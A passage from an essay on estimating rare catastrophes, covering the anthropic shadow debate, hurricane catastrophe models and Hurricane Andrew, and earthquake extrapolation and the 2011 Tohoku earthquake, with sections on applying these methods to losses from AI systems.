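The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high as that. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in past frequencies as a guide to events that would certainly cause extinction. They apply the argument to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares. For instance, geologists could never find a crater from a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth in the last million years, because the impact would have wiped out humans or their ancestors. Evidence from elsewhere, such as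 supernovae in other galaxies, reduces the bias.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the bias disappears once the survivors use all their evidence. Suppose they look back over n periods and find k eruptions, none of them fatal. The probability of that history is proportional to

(PQ)^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) = Q^k × P^k (1 − P)^(n−k)

The factor Q^k does not depend on P, so it does not affect which value of P fits best. The rest is the formula for a coin that lands heads k times in n flips, so the best-fitting value is the observed frequency, k/n.

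Ćirković and colleagues get the factor of 5.5 by assuming that P is known and working out what survivors would expect to find in their past. Real survivors know the frequency of past eruptions and want to find P. If they took their survival for granted, an eruption in one period out of 11 would suggest that P is about one half. But long survival is strong evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that this evidence cancels the upward correction. He considers leaving it out a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake of ignoring how likely something was before the latest evidence arrived.

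Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a planet with no extinction risk. The Martian would have existed whatever happened here, so she can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that a human can draw the same conclusion, because she has the same facts about volcanoes and learns nothing more about them from knowing that she is the human and not the Martian. This step is the most open to dispute, because philosophers disagree about how facts about one's own identity should affect probabilities, and Thomas acknowledges the controversy. His reply is still the stronger argument, since it uses survival as evidence, while Ćirković and colleagues assume it from the start.

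If every eruption is fatal, k must be zero and the formula reduces to (1 − P)^n, which for small P is the same expression that produced the rule of three. Thomas therefore holds that the rule applies to extinction too. His approach gives a different estimate for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy all the planets nearby. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid survivor bias by relying on Earth's late formation, which would be unlikely for an inhabited planet if such events were frequent. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that the average interval between events is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas uses the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang directly and gets at least 4.5 billion, which is about 13.7 divided by three.

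For AI, the dispute makes little practical difference. Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on natural hazards, because deep history seldom contains evidence about man-made ones. If they are right, a few years without an AI-caused extinction are no evidence of safety. If Thomas is right, those years are ordinary evidence, but the rule of three shows that it is weak.

### When base-rate triage works

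Base-rate triage works when events are many, independent, limited in size and produced by a stable process. Robotaxi crashes nearly meet all four conditions. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. At those rates, Waymo had about 64 crashes over that distance and human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be chance. Most crashes have separate causes, each can injure only the people nearby, and roads change slowly, so a city official can reasonably use such figures to forecast next year's crashes.

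The method misleads when any one of the conditions fails.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it | AI harm that fails the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Many events | A count of zero fits a negligible risk and a serious one equally well | A pandemic that begins with an AI-assisted biological weapon |
| Independent events | Thousands of trouble-free users may amount to a single observation | A faulty update to a model that thousands of hospitals use |
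| Bounded size | The recorded average leaves out the largest losses | An AI-run cyberattack that could stop at one company or spread to a national power grid |
| Stable process | Past rates describe systems that have since changed | Harmful chatbot responses to suicidal users, which became much rarer per conversation during 2025 |

When a record is large, it is easy to overlook whether its observations are independent. Say 5,000 hospitals use the same model for a year without a serious fault. If faults would occur independently at each hospital, the record contains 5,000 hospital-years of evidence, and the rule of three puts the upper bound at 0.06 percent a year for each hospital. If a fault would strike all of them at once, the record contains only one model-year, and the upper bound is three faults a year.

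An official has to check the conditions separately for each harm, because a product can meet them for some harms and not others. Waymo's injury crashes are common enough to count, and the company estimates that it has had 841 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles. Deaths are rarer, so estimating their rate takes a longer record. If a software update made every car in the fleet run red lights on the same morning, the crashes would be neither independent nor part of a stable process, and no number of safe miles with earlier software could rule out such a failure.

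## How catastrophe modellers simulate storms that have not happened

Hurricane insurance does not meet most of the conditions for base-rate triage. Severe hurricanes are rare, a single one can damage more than 100,000 homes, and the property in its path changes from decade to decade. Insurers still have to set prices every year, so many use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of years of storms and estimate the financial losses each storm would cause if it struck today's buildings.

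Don Friedman outlined the approach in the 1970s, and Karen Clark, who worked for an insurance company, turned it into a tool insurers could use. *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (Clark, 1986) describes a hurricane model in enough detail for a reader to follow each step.

### Why past losses mislead

Clark argued that averaging past hurricane losses and adjusting them for inflation is a poor way for an insurer to estimate next year's losses, because people, buildings and repair costs change too much between one rare event and the next. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 caused losses of $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 prices. Some researchers thought the same earthquake would cost more than $30 billion if it struck in the 1980s, so adjusting for inflation alone would have missed about 85 percent of the loss.

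Florida had the same problem with hurricanes. The value of insured property on the state's coast rose from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993 (Lecomte and Gahagan, *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida*, 1998). The 1970s and 1980s also brought few hurricanes. Insurers' claims files from those decades therefore reflected unusually calm weather and a much smaller stock of buildings than the coast had by 1993.

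Clark modelled storms separately from the buildings they damage. She assumed that the probabilities of different storms stay the same over time, so a hurricane from 1900 was still good evidence about hurricanes in 1986. An insurer could update the building data every year. This let her use a long record of storms even though the record of losses was short and out of date.

### From 86 years of weather to 2,000

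Clark's data covered the 86 years from 1900 to 1985, when 113 hurricanes made landfall in the United States. No hurricanes made landfall in 26 of those years, one did in 29 of them, and more than four did in only one year. She fitted a negative binomial distribution to these counts, a standard formula for counts that vary somewhat more than independent events would. The fitted distribution gives a 2.3 percent chance of more than four landfalls in a year, compared with 1.2 percent in the record. For each simulated year, the computer draws the number of hurricanes from this distribution.

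The next step gives each hurricane a landfall site. Several stretches of coast had no recorded storms, but Clark did not think that their risk was zero. She divided the coast from Texas to Maine into segments of 50 nautical miles and replaced each segment's count with a weighted average of its own count and those of the five segments on either side. If C₀ is the segment's own count and Cₙ is the sum of the two counts n segments away, the smoothed count is

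F = 0.30C₀ + 0.252C₁ + 0.14C₂ + 0.028C₃ − 0.04C₄ − 0.03C₅

Suppose a segment has no recorded storms but each of its ten neighbours has two. Its smoothed count is then 1.4, so simulated storms will strike it 70 percent as often as they would if it also had two. Modellers still reason this way. Robert Muir-Wood, chief scientist at the modelling firm RMS, told Lewis (2007, *In Nature's Casino*) that Georgia had "just been lucky" and that there was no physical reason for it to escape the hurricanes that hit Florida and South Carolina.

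The computer then draws four values that determine how severe the storm is: the air pressure at its centre, the distance from the centre to the strongest winds, its forward speed and its direction. Pressure matters most, because lower pressure means stronger winds. Clark fitted smooth curves to the values from recorded storms and drew from those curves. They extend beyond the observed range, so a simulated storm can have a lower pressure than any on record, which would be impossible if the values were drawn directly from the records.

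Clark had little data for these curves. Even after she pooled storms from stretches of coast 400 nautical miles long, some pools held fewer than ten. Meteorologists set limits on each value, "somewhat subjectively" in her words, and the computer drew a new value whenever one fell outside them. The largest possible storm in the model therefore depended partly on expert judgement, as does the largest possible earthquake in many seismic models.

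Once a storm has its characteristics, standard formulas give the wind speed in each postcode area as the storm moves inland and weakens. Engineering studies supply a damage factor for each wind speed, and a second factor adjusts for the age and construction of the buildings:

loss = insured value × damage factor × vulnerability factor

If an area has $50 million of insured property, the wind destroys 10 percent of a typical building's value, and the local houses are 20 percent more fragile than average, the loss is $6 million. The computer adds up the losses for every area and storm in the year, then starts the next year.

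Clark ran the model for 2,000 years on a hypothetical insurer with $7.17 billion of insured property. It gave these results:

| Measure | Loss |
|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $9.0 million |
| Loss exceeded in 1 year in 5 | $10.0 million |
| Loss exceeded in 1 year in 10 | $24.2 million |
| Loss exceeded in 1 year in 20 | $44.8 million |
| Loss exceeded in 1 year in 100 (the 99 percent level) | $117.9 million |

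The insurer would need to collect about $9.0 million a year to break even on hurricanes in the long run, although its losses would be below that amount in almost four years out of five. Clark warned that in a run of quiet years, insurers may compete for business in dangerous areas until they charge nothing extra for catastrophes. When she divided Louisiana into eight zones, every zone had no losses in at least 80 percent of simulated years, but the expected loss per insured dollar was almost six times as high in the riskiest zone as in the safest.

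Clark also acknowledged that she could not validate these results directly, because there were "no actual data to compare to the model output". Nobody had 2,000 years of claims for a fixed set of buildings. She proposed testing the assumptions instead, by checking that simulated storms resembled recorded ones and that the damage factors reproduced the losses from real storms, though data on those losses were often unavailable. Such tests can find errors in the range where records exist, but they are little help in checking the most extreme storms. She argued that insurers had to make decisions anyway and had no better estimate. This is a good reason to prefer the model to an average of old losses, but it does not show that the $117.9 million figure is accurate.

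### How to read an event table

Current models have three modules. Latchman's *Quantifying the Risk of Natural Catastrophes* describes a hazard module that simulates events, a vulnerability module that converts their intensity into damage, and a financial module that converts damage into insured losses. The vulnerability module gives a range of damage for each wind speed, because similar houses can fare differently in the same storm. The financial module applies the terms of each policy. If repairs cost $80,000 and the policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $50,000 limit, the insurer pays $50,000.

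The hazard module's output is the event set, which often covers 10,000 simulated years. These are 10,000 possible versions of a single year, such as 2027, and not a forecast of the next 10,000 years. Once the other modules have calculated the losses, each event becomes a row in an event loss table, with a yearly rate and a loss. Stephenson, Hunter and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a More Dynamical Paradigm for Natural Catastrophe Risk Modeling*, use an artificial table with 55,000 rows, but three are enough to show how the measures work:

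| Event | Yearly rate | Loss ($ million) | Rate × loss ($ million) | Chance in a year of a loss this large or larger | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate storm | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 11.5% | 9 years |
| Severe storm | 0.02 | 200 | 4 | 2.2% | 46 years |
| Extreme storm | 0.002 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 500 years |

The expected annual loss is 1 + 4 + 10 = $15 million, and the extreme storm accounts for two thirds of it. Yet a 30-year record has a 94 percent chance, e^(−0.002 × 30), of containing no extreme storm. Insurers who averaged the losses in those records would, on average, estimate $5 million a year, a third of the correct figure. About half of all 30-year records would contain neither the severe storm nor the extreme one.

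The exceedance probability of $100 million is the chance that a year's loss will be larger than that. Either of the two bigger storms would cause such a loss, and their combined rate is 0.022 a year, so the probability is 1 − e^(−0.022), or 2.2 percent. The return period is one divided by this probability, or 46 years here. The name is misleading because such losses don't arrive at regular intervals. As Latchman points out, a loss with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded each year has a 9.6 percent chance of being exceeded at least once in ten years.

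Insurers often plan for the 100-year loss, the amount that a year's loss has a 1 percent chance of exceeding. In the table it is $200 million, because larger losses are much rarer than once in 100 years. Deleting the extreme storm from the table would leave the 100-year loss at $200 million but reduce the expected annual loss by two thirds.

Tail value at risk avoids this blind spot by averaging the losses in all the years beyond the chosen point. Counting only the largest storm in each year, the worst 1 percent of years consists of 0.2 percent with an extreme storm and 0.8 percent with a severe one:

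(0.2 × 5,000 + 0.8 × 200) / 1 = $1,160 million

Without the extreme storm, this figure would drop to $200 million. An organisation that sets its safety budget by a 100-year loss can therefore leave out the event that adds most to its average loss, and tail value at risk would show the omission.

The 100-year loss also differs from the loss in a 100-year storm. Clark uses Texas to explain the difference in PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). Most models put the state's 100-year loss at about $40 billion, because a storm of 100-year strength would usually strike thinly populated coast. The same storm would cost more than $50 billion anywhere around Galveston or Houston, and possibly more than $150 billion.

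Storms can also arrive in clusters. In the winter of 2013–14, four European windstorms cost insurers $1.38 billion, $0.96 billion, $0.47 billion and $0.36 billion. The largest accounted for less than half of the combined loss of more than $3 billion. Stephenson and colleagues explain that simulations from event tables usually treat storms as independent, although background weather patterns can make several more likely at once. They find that estimates of the largest yearly totals depend heavily on how a modeller handles clustering.

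### Hurricane Andrew

Clark founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in 1987 to sell her model. By the summer of 1992, the model put the cost of a major hurricane in Miami at more than $30 billion. Clark recalls in PropertyCasualty360 that insurers thought the worst hurricane anywhere on the coast would cost about $7 billion. They estimated possible losses from the premiums they collected and did not track how much property they had insured in each place.

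Hurricane Andrew struck Homestead, south of Miami, on 24 August 1992. Within hours, AIR faxed its clients an estimate that the storm would cost $13 billion. In Insurance Journal's *30 Years After Hurricane Andrew, Karen Clark Affirmed Her Models* (2022), Clark remembers one client betting her "5 quid" that the cost would not exceed $6 billion. The costliest hurricane until then, Hugo in 1989, had cost about $4 billion. Three weeks after Andrew, The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane Iniki Adds to Burden Of US Insurers* (1992) still reported an estimate of $7.8 billion.

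Insured losses came to $15.5 billion, and AIR Worldwide (2017), as the firm later called itself, says that 11 insurers became insolvent. Lecomte and Gahagan count ten, attributing nine directly to the storm and one to the levy that Florida imposed on surviving insurers to pay the failed companies' claims.

Andrew was a good test of the model's property data and damage factors. Clark's estimate was 16 percent too low, and she had warned that losses would be higher if builders had ignored the building codes, which the authorities had not strictly enforced. But she already knew the storm's path and strength, so her estimate would have been the same whether such storms came once in 30 years or once in 300. A single storm therefore could not confirm the model's yearly storm rates, though it was enough to refute the belief that losses would never exceed $7 billion.

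Hurricane Andrew also supported Clark's argument about past losses. In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, Clark (1992) wrote that Andrew was only about as intense as Hugo, by the measurements then available, but had struck a much more populated area. Meteorologists later upgraded Andrew to the highest category, so the two storms were less alike than she thought. The effect of new building is clearer when the storm stays the same. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) reports that modellers expect Andrew would cost insurers $70 billion to $100 billion if it followed the same track today.

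The models did worse with Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Insurance Journal's *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (2025) reports that the models overestimated the strength of New Orleans's levees, undervalued commercial property and did not fully account for the storm surge. AIR Worldwide (2006) said that, before the storm, its event set already contained losses as large as Katrina's and larger. But a matching total does not show that a model had the right losses in the right places. Clark wrote in Carrier Management (2015) that the loss was not so large that the models should have missed it.

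Simulating more years does not reduce the error from leaving a source of damage out of the model. Clark's 1986 model calculated damage from wind alone, so it would have left out flood damage whether it simulated 2,000 years or two million.

Models can give widely different estimates even for a single known storm. Lewis reports that three firms estimated the cost of the 1926 Miami hurricane, if it struck the modern city, at $63 billion, $80 billion and $106 billion. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, the guide to an open modelling platform, explains that users can check models against claims only for the more frequent events and have to rely on expert judgement for the rarest.

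### Variations on the past

In *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (September 2026), Gao criticises the usual method of building event sets as "parametric cloning and variation of historical events", which expands a few hundred recorded storms into tens of thousands of simulated ones.

The criticism is partly unfair, because Clark's method can produce storms stronger than any on record and place them where no storm has been recorded. But it is right about the rates. If the 86 years in her data were unusually quiet, the 2,000 simulated years will be too quiet as well. The problem is worst for the strongest storms, because only four hurricanes are known to have struck the mainland United States at Category 5, the highest intensity, since 1900. If they occur independently at a constant rate, a 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about once in 12 years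 to once in 116, and simulating more years cannot narrow it.

Gao proposes generating the storms with an AI weather model. The model produces global weather ten days at a time, starting each run from the last day of the previous one. In a trial it produced 50 years of weather in 65 hours, with 2,157 cyclones over and around North America. Gao acknowledges that the simulated cyclones were weaker than real ones and suggests correcting them with historical observations and established statistics for extremes. The rarest storms would then still depend on the historical record, and the AI model also learned from past weather.

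In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can go beyond its training data. They trained a model on rainfall in southeast Texas after removing the 96 most extreme storm records, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave it the first hours of rain from each removed storm and had it generate 32 possible continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its real peak intensity. This is encouraging, but the researchers had set the model to produce extreme storms, so the results do not show how often such storms occur. They therefore say that generated storms should count as scenarios, not as extra years of record.

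Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used another technique to find plausible but unobserved storms. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to its starting conditions in a weather model until the simulated storm turned towards the US East Coast. The altered storm resembled Hurricane Sandy of 2012 but had a much lower central pressure. Emergency planners can use this method to see what to prepare for, but it does not supply the yearly rate that an event table needs.

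### Which parts have a counterpart in AI

This method suits storms because physics links air pressure to wind, engineers can measure how wind damages roofs, buildings have addresses and prices, and storms do not adapt to defences. AI risks share some of these advantages, but the three modules do not apply to them equally well.

The financial module and its property data are the parts of a catastrophe model that transfer best to AI risk. A health regulator could list which hospitals use which AI model, for what tasks, and what a day without it would cost. Hospitals and suppliers would need to disclose this information, but nobody would need to forecast a catastrophe. Insurers could have made a similar list of their Florida properties before Hurricane Andrew, and those that did not were unprepared for the loss. Insurance Journal warns that a model with bad exposure data will give a "confident,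 precise, and wrong answer".

The vulnerability part of a catastrophe model has a partial counterpart for AI risks. A hospital can switch off an AI system for an hour in a drill and count how many procedures stop. It can learn less about a month-long outage at every hospital in the region, because staff and patients could not move elsewhere. No drill could measure the death toll of an AI-assisted pandemic, though epidemiologists can model how different diseases spread.

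The hazard module is the hardest to reproduce for AI. No equation connects an AI model's test scores to the number of attacks criminals will carry out with it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the absence of an intentional act as one of the classic conditions for insuring a risk. Hurricanes meet that condition, but attackers choose their targets and change tactics when a defence works. Clark's assumption of a stable hazard is also much weaker for AI, since each new model can change what attackers can do. Even storms no longer fit that assumption perfectly, because extreme rainfall is projected to intensify by about 7 percent for each degree Celsius of warming.

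Without a record of AI catastrophes, modellers can borrow data from similar events, much as Clark borrowed storms from neighbouring stretches of coast. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) suggests using cloud outages, attacks through software suppliers and faulty model updates, and calls such analogies the only way to estimate how AI losses would occur together. A cloud outage is a reasonable analogy for a model that fails at thousands of hospitals, because both failures spread through a shared supplier, but it is of little use for a biological attack. Modellers therefore have to fill some of the gaps with expert judgement.

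If the extreme event in the table were an AI failure with a known cost of $5 billion but a rate anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.02 a year, the table's expected annual loss could be anywhere from $6 million to $105 million.

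## How seismologists estimate earthquakes larger than any on record

Seismologists estimate how often great earthquakes occur by counting small ones. They rely on the Gutenberg-Richter law, which describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they become larger:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or above, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. When b is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each increase of one in magnitude. A region with ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or above should have one of magnitude 7 or above every ten years and one of magnitude 9 or above every 1,000 years, even if its records contain nothing larger than 7.

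Each step up in magnitude also releases about 32 times as much energy. Earthquakes one magnitude larger are ten times rarer, so together they release about 3.2 times as much energy. If the law holds up to some maximum magnitude and then stops, the top unit of magnitude accounts for 68 percent of the energy. Raising the assumed maximum from 8 to 9 barely changes the number of earthquakes but more than triples their total energy. Under this law, earthquake energy follows a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of about two thirds, so its average would be infinite without an upper limit. Damage is not proportional to energy, because it also depends on where people live, but the assumed maximum can still affect the estimate more than any other number.

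The extrapolation is also sensitive to the data. Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar (2011), in *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, count large earthquakes on the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under northern Japan. Before March 2011, the record since 1600 contained 78 of magnitude 7 or above, including four of magnitude 8 or above. The years since 1900 contributed 43 of the 78 but only one of the four. Extending these counts to magnitude 9 gives very different average intervals:

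| Record | Interval if b = 1 | Interval if b comes from the counts themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Since 1600 | 530 years | 2,000 years |
| Since 1900 | 260 years | 4,800 years |

The older record probably misses many magnitude 7 earthquakes, and the last column depends on a few great earthquakes. All four figures also rest on the assumption that the law extends to magnitude 9.

Extrapolating from small earthquakes can overestimate the rate of very large ones, even with a large sample. *The Largest Expected Earthquake Magnitudes in Japan* (Zöller, Holschneider and colleagues, 2014) used more than 4,000 earthquakes from across the country between 2003 and 2012. A simple extrapolation implied 82 earthquakes of magnitude 9 or above in the 1,328 years of Japan's historical catalogue, which contains one. Small earthquakes come in clusters of aftershocks, which distort the rate. The paper therefore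 used the small earthquakes only to estimate b, which measures how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude increases. It took the rate from large earthquakes since 1901 and allowed for uncertainty in both. It found about a 20 percent chance of a magnitude 9 earthquake somewhere in Japan in any 30 years. At a constant rate, that would still mean about ten in 1,328 years, so the estimate may be too high.

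### Why a catalogue says little about the maximum

A fault's maximum magnitude affects only the largest magnitudes in an earthquake catalogue, where there are few events or none. If a fault produced a magnitude 9 earthquake once every 500 years on average, a century of records would probably contain none and would look much like the record of a fault that could not exceed magnitude 8.5.

In *Tohoku earthquake*, Kagan and Jackson (2011) analysed earthquakes between Japan and Kamchatka from 1977 to 2010 to estimate the "corner magnitude", above which earthquakes become much rarer than the Gutenberg-Richter law predicts. The data ruled out a corner below about 8.2 but set no upper limit. A catalogue can therefore show that a proposed maximum is too low, but not that larger earthquakes are impossible.

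### Evidence from outside the catalogue

Seismometers have recorded earthquakes for only about a century. Japan's written records go back to 599, but few from before 1603 are detailed enough to show how large an earthquake was. Geologists can look back several thousand years by searching for sand that tsunamis carried inland.

An imperial chronicle describes an earthquake in 869, now called the Jogan earthquake, so violent that people in northern Japan could not stand. A tsunami then flooded far inland, but the chronicle does not make clear how far. Okamura (2012), in *Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami*, explains how researchers at AIST, a national research institute, worked out the distance. They took soil samples from rice fields after the harvest, looked for layers of sand, and carbon-dated plant fragments just above and below each layer. Around Sendai, the sand from 869 reached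 at least 4 kilometres inland from today's coast. Similar layers had formed roughly every 500 years.

The team then simulated tsunamis from several types and sizes of earthquake and compared the flooded areas with the sand. They chose a magnitude 8.4 earthquake, in which a fault area 200 kilometres long and 100 kilometres wide slipped by 7 metres. This magnitude was a minimum, because they did not know how far the flooding extended north and south, and because water can travel further than the sand it carries, as it did by 1 to 2 kilometres in 2011.

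Plate movement provides a separate estimate of the maximum magnitude. The Pacific plate moves towards Japan by about 8 centimetres a year, and where the two plates are locked together, strain builds up until an earthquake releases it. Seismologists calculate the build-up from the locked area, the plate's speed and the stiffness of the rock, then work out how large the biggest earthquakes must be to release it all. If b = 1 and the rate of smaller earthquakes is fixed, the energy of the largest earthquake rises with the cube of the build-up. Estimating twice the true build-up therefore makes the estimated maximum magnitude about 0.6 too high.

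Seismologists also compare similar faults. Kagan and Jackson applied the plate-movement method to the world's major subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another. They estimated corner magnitudes of about 9.0 to 9.7, with no statistically significant differences between zones. This suggests that a zone without a magnitude 9 earthquake on record may simply not have had one yet. Seismologists had published estimates of this kind before 2011, ranging from 8.5 to 9.6.

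The weak point in these estimates is the share of the plate boundary that is locked. Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar report that past earthquakes on the Japan Trench accounted for at most a quarter of the plate movement, so some scientists concluded that most of the rest was slipping harmlessly. But several studies of satellite positioning data suggested that half or more of the boundary was locked. The argument for harmless slip was partly circular, because the lack of giant earthquakes on record was treated as evidence of harmless slip, which was then treated as a reason not to expect giant earthquakes.

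### Hazard maps and logic trees

Engineers and planners need to know how strongly the ground may shake at a particular place. Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis combines all the earthquakes that could affect it. Fujiwara, Morikawa and colleagues, in *Revision of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment for Japan*, describe the steps behind the country's national maps. Analysts list the possible earthquakes around a site and estimate the probability, magnitude and distance of each. Using measurements from past earthquakes, they then estimate the chance that each one will shake the site beyond a chosen strength. If the earthquakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

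P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

Suppose three faults, acting independently, have a 10, 5 and 2 percent chance of shaking a school severely within 30 years. The chance that at least one of them does is 16 percent. Repeating the calculation for other strengths of shaking gives the site's exceedance probabilities, which are the chances that shaking there will exceed each strength. An earthquake left out of the calculation adds nothing to these probabilities.

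When analysts disagree about an input such as the maximum magnitude, they can use a logic tree to keep rival models in the calculation. Each branch is a model, and its weight reflects how credible the analysts find it. Suppose they give 80 percent of the weight to a model with a maximum of 8.2 and 20 percent to one in which a magnitude 9 earthquake strikes every 600 years on average. The weighted rate of magnitude 9 earthquakes is 0.2/600, or once in 3,000 years. If such an earthquake would cost $300 billion, it adds $100 million to the expected annual loss, which the analysts would have left out if they had used only the model they favored.

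The weights are still judgements, and the average hides how far apart the models are. The expected annual loss from magnitude 9 earthquakes is zero in one branch and $500 million in the other. A government deciding what to spend needs to see both figures.

### The 2011 Tohoku earthquake

Japan's official earthquake forecasts come from the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion. Its *Long-Term Evaluation of Seismic Activity from off Sanriku to off Boso* (2002) warned that scarce data made the magnitudes and probabilities uncertain. The 2009 partial revision divided the sea off north-eastern Japan into areas and based each area's forecast on past earthquakes there. The table shows the revision's main forecasts and a separate official forecast for Miyagi that Fujiwara and colleagues report.

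| Area | Expected magnitude | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Sanriku | About 8.0 | 0.2–10% |
| Central Sanriku | No estimate | No estimate |
| Miyagi | About 7.5 | 99% |
| Southern Sanriku, near the trench | About 7.7, or 8.0 if linked with Miyagi | 80–90% |
| Fukushima | About 7.4 | 7% or less |
| Ibaraki | 6.7–7.2 | 90% or more |
| Anywhere along the trench (earthquakes with unusually large tsunamis) | About 8.2 | About 20% |

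Later accounts disagree about the assumed maximum magnitude. Kagan and Jackson put it at around 7.7, while Kawase, in *After the unexpected extreme event*, gives a limit of 8.3. The highest figure in the 2009 forecast is 8.2, and only one area has a figure of 7.7. The 8.3 may come from a 1968 earthquake, which the forecast lists as 7.9 on one magnitude scale and 8.3 on another.

Strictly, these were forecasts of the next earthquake, not physical limits. But the hazard mapmakers also needed a limit for earthquakes the forecasts did not cover, and they set it at the largest past such event in each area, between magnitude 7.0 and 7.5. Fujiwara and colleagues, who worked on the maps, recall warnings that this could lead to underestimates. But many of those involved opposed any limit above the largest past event. The official forecast gave a large earthquake off central Sanriku a fairly low probability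 because nobody knew of a past one there.

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake ruptured several of these areas at once, including central Sanriku, Miyagi, Fukushima and Ibaraki. The rupture was more than 400 kilometres long and about 200 kilometres wide, and it released about 16 times as much energy as a magnitude 8.2 earthquake. The earthquake and its tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people and caused more than $300 billion in damage.

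The forecasts were partly right. The rupture began off Miyagi, where the forecast probability of a large earthquake was 99 percent. The hazard map came close to the actual shaking in Miyagi but badly underestimated it in Fukushima and northern Ibaraki. Fujiwara and colleagues think preparing for the magnitude 8.2 tsunami earthquakes in the forecast might have saved some lives, especially from Fukushima southwards.

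AIST had sent its results on the Jogan tsunami to the Headquarters in spring 2010, but the official assessment was not due until April 2011, a month after the disaster. Okamura does not know how much an earlier announcement would have helped, since defences take time to build, but believes it would at least have alerted more people. The evidence was also incomplete. *About 500-yr interval of huge and widespread paleotsunamis along the Sanriku coast* points out that researchers had found no trace of the Jogan tsunami further north, which made it harder to recognise as a predecessor of the 2011 tsunami.

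In the second edition of the *Long-Term Evaluation* (2011), the Headquarters admitted that its method had been unable to forecast the earthquake. It counted five giant tsunamis in 2,500 years, including the latest, with an average interval of about 600 years. It estimated that just before the disaster, the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years had been 10 to 20 percent. This is higher than the 5 percent that a constant rate of once in 600 years would give, because the Headquarters assumed that the risk grows with the time since the last such earthquake, which had occurred 500 to 600 years earlier.

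### Bad assumptions or bad luck

Kawase defends the forecasters, arguing that 110 years of data could not have revealed such a rare event. On this view, anyone who works from a short record must accept some risk of failure.

*Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck* (2011) puts more of the blame on the mapmakers' assumptions. They took the apparent absence of giant earthquakes from the record as a sign that none would happen off Tohoku. They seemed to have support from a theory that predicted a subduction zone's largest earthquake from the age and speed of the sinking plate. In 1980, two seismologists had used this approach to estimate a maximum magnitude of 8.2 to 8.35 for the area. The giant Sumatra earthquake of 2004 contradicted the theory, but the mapmakers did not revise the limit.

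The timing was bad luck, because even the Headquarters' later calculation gave the earthquake at most a one-in-five chance over 30 years. But leaving it out altogether was a mistake, because the tsunami sands, the satellite measurements and the Sumatra earthquake were all known before 2011 and together justified at least a small weight in a logic tree. Fujiwara and colleagues partly blame the lack of a working framework for handling uncertainty. They later compared three models, one of which dropped the separate areas and applied a single Gutenberg-Richter law to the whole region, up to magnitude 9.5.

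Government disaster planners adopted "maximum class" scenarios, which describe the worst earthquake and tsunami that could happen, whether or not anything similar is on record. Okamura warns that science cannot yet determine the worst case, so planners may assume needlessly large events. Shishikura (2014), in *Recent Issues Affecting Forecast of Subduction Zone Great Earthquakes in Japan*, notes that the scenarios are not based on geological evidence of past earthquakes. Because the scenarios include no yearly rate of occurrence, they are more useful for planning evacuation routes than for setting a budget.

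### Applying the method to AI

Anyone who treats the worst AI loss so far as the limit repeats the mistake made off Tohoku, with a far shorter record. Applying the Gutenberg-Richter law to AI losses is harder to justify. Seismologists can use the law to extrapolate from small earthquakes to great ones because both come from the same process, the sudden slip of faults under strain. If the largest AI losses come from a different process than small ones, the rate of small losses is little help in estimating the rate of the largest.

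The closest attempt is in cyber insurance. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that hit at least two organisations, and found more than 150. They measured size by the number of victims because the claims did not show total economic losses. Events ten times larger were five to seven times rarer. From this they estimated that an event 100 times larger than the largest in those years would occur about once in 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion.

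Henderson and colleagues' figures imply a tail exponent of roughly 0.7 to 0.85, so, as with earthquakes, the average loss depends heavily on the assumed maximum. The four known catastrophes in the data were all among the ten events with the most victims, which suggests that victim numbers are a reasonable guide to size. Henderson and colleagues assert that one distribution produces both small and catastrophic events, but their statistical test can show only that this is plausible. Even the four catastrophes had different kinds of causes, including a faulty software update as well as criminal attacks.

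Nuclear accidents are stronger evidence that losses from a technology can follow a stable pattern. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) divided incidents from 1957 to 2011 into five periods. The tail exponent was about 0.7 in all five, indicating a much heavier tail than safety analyses had predicted.

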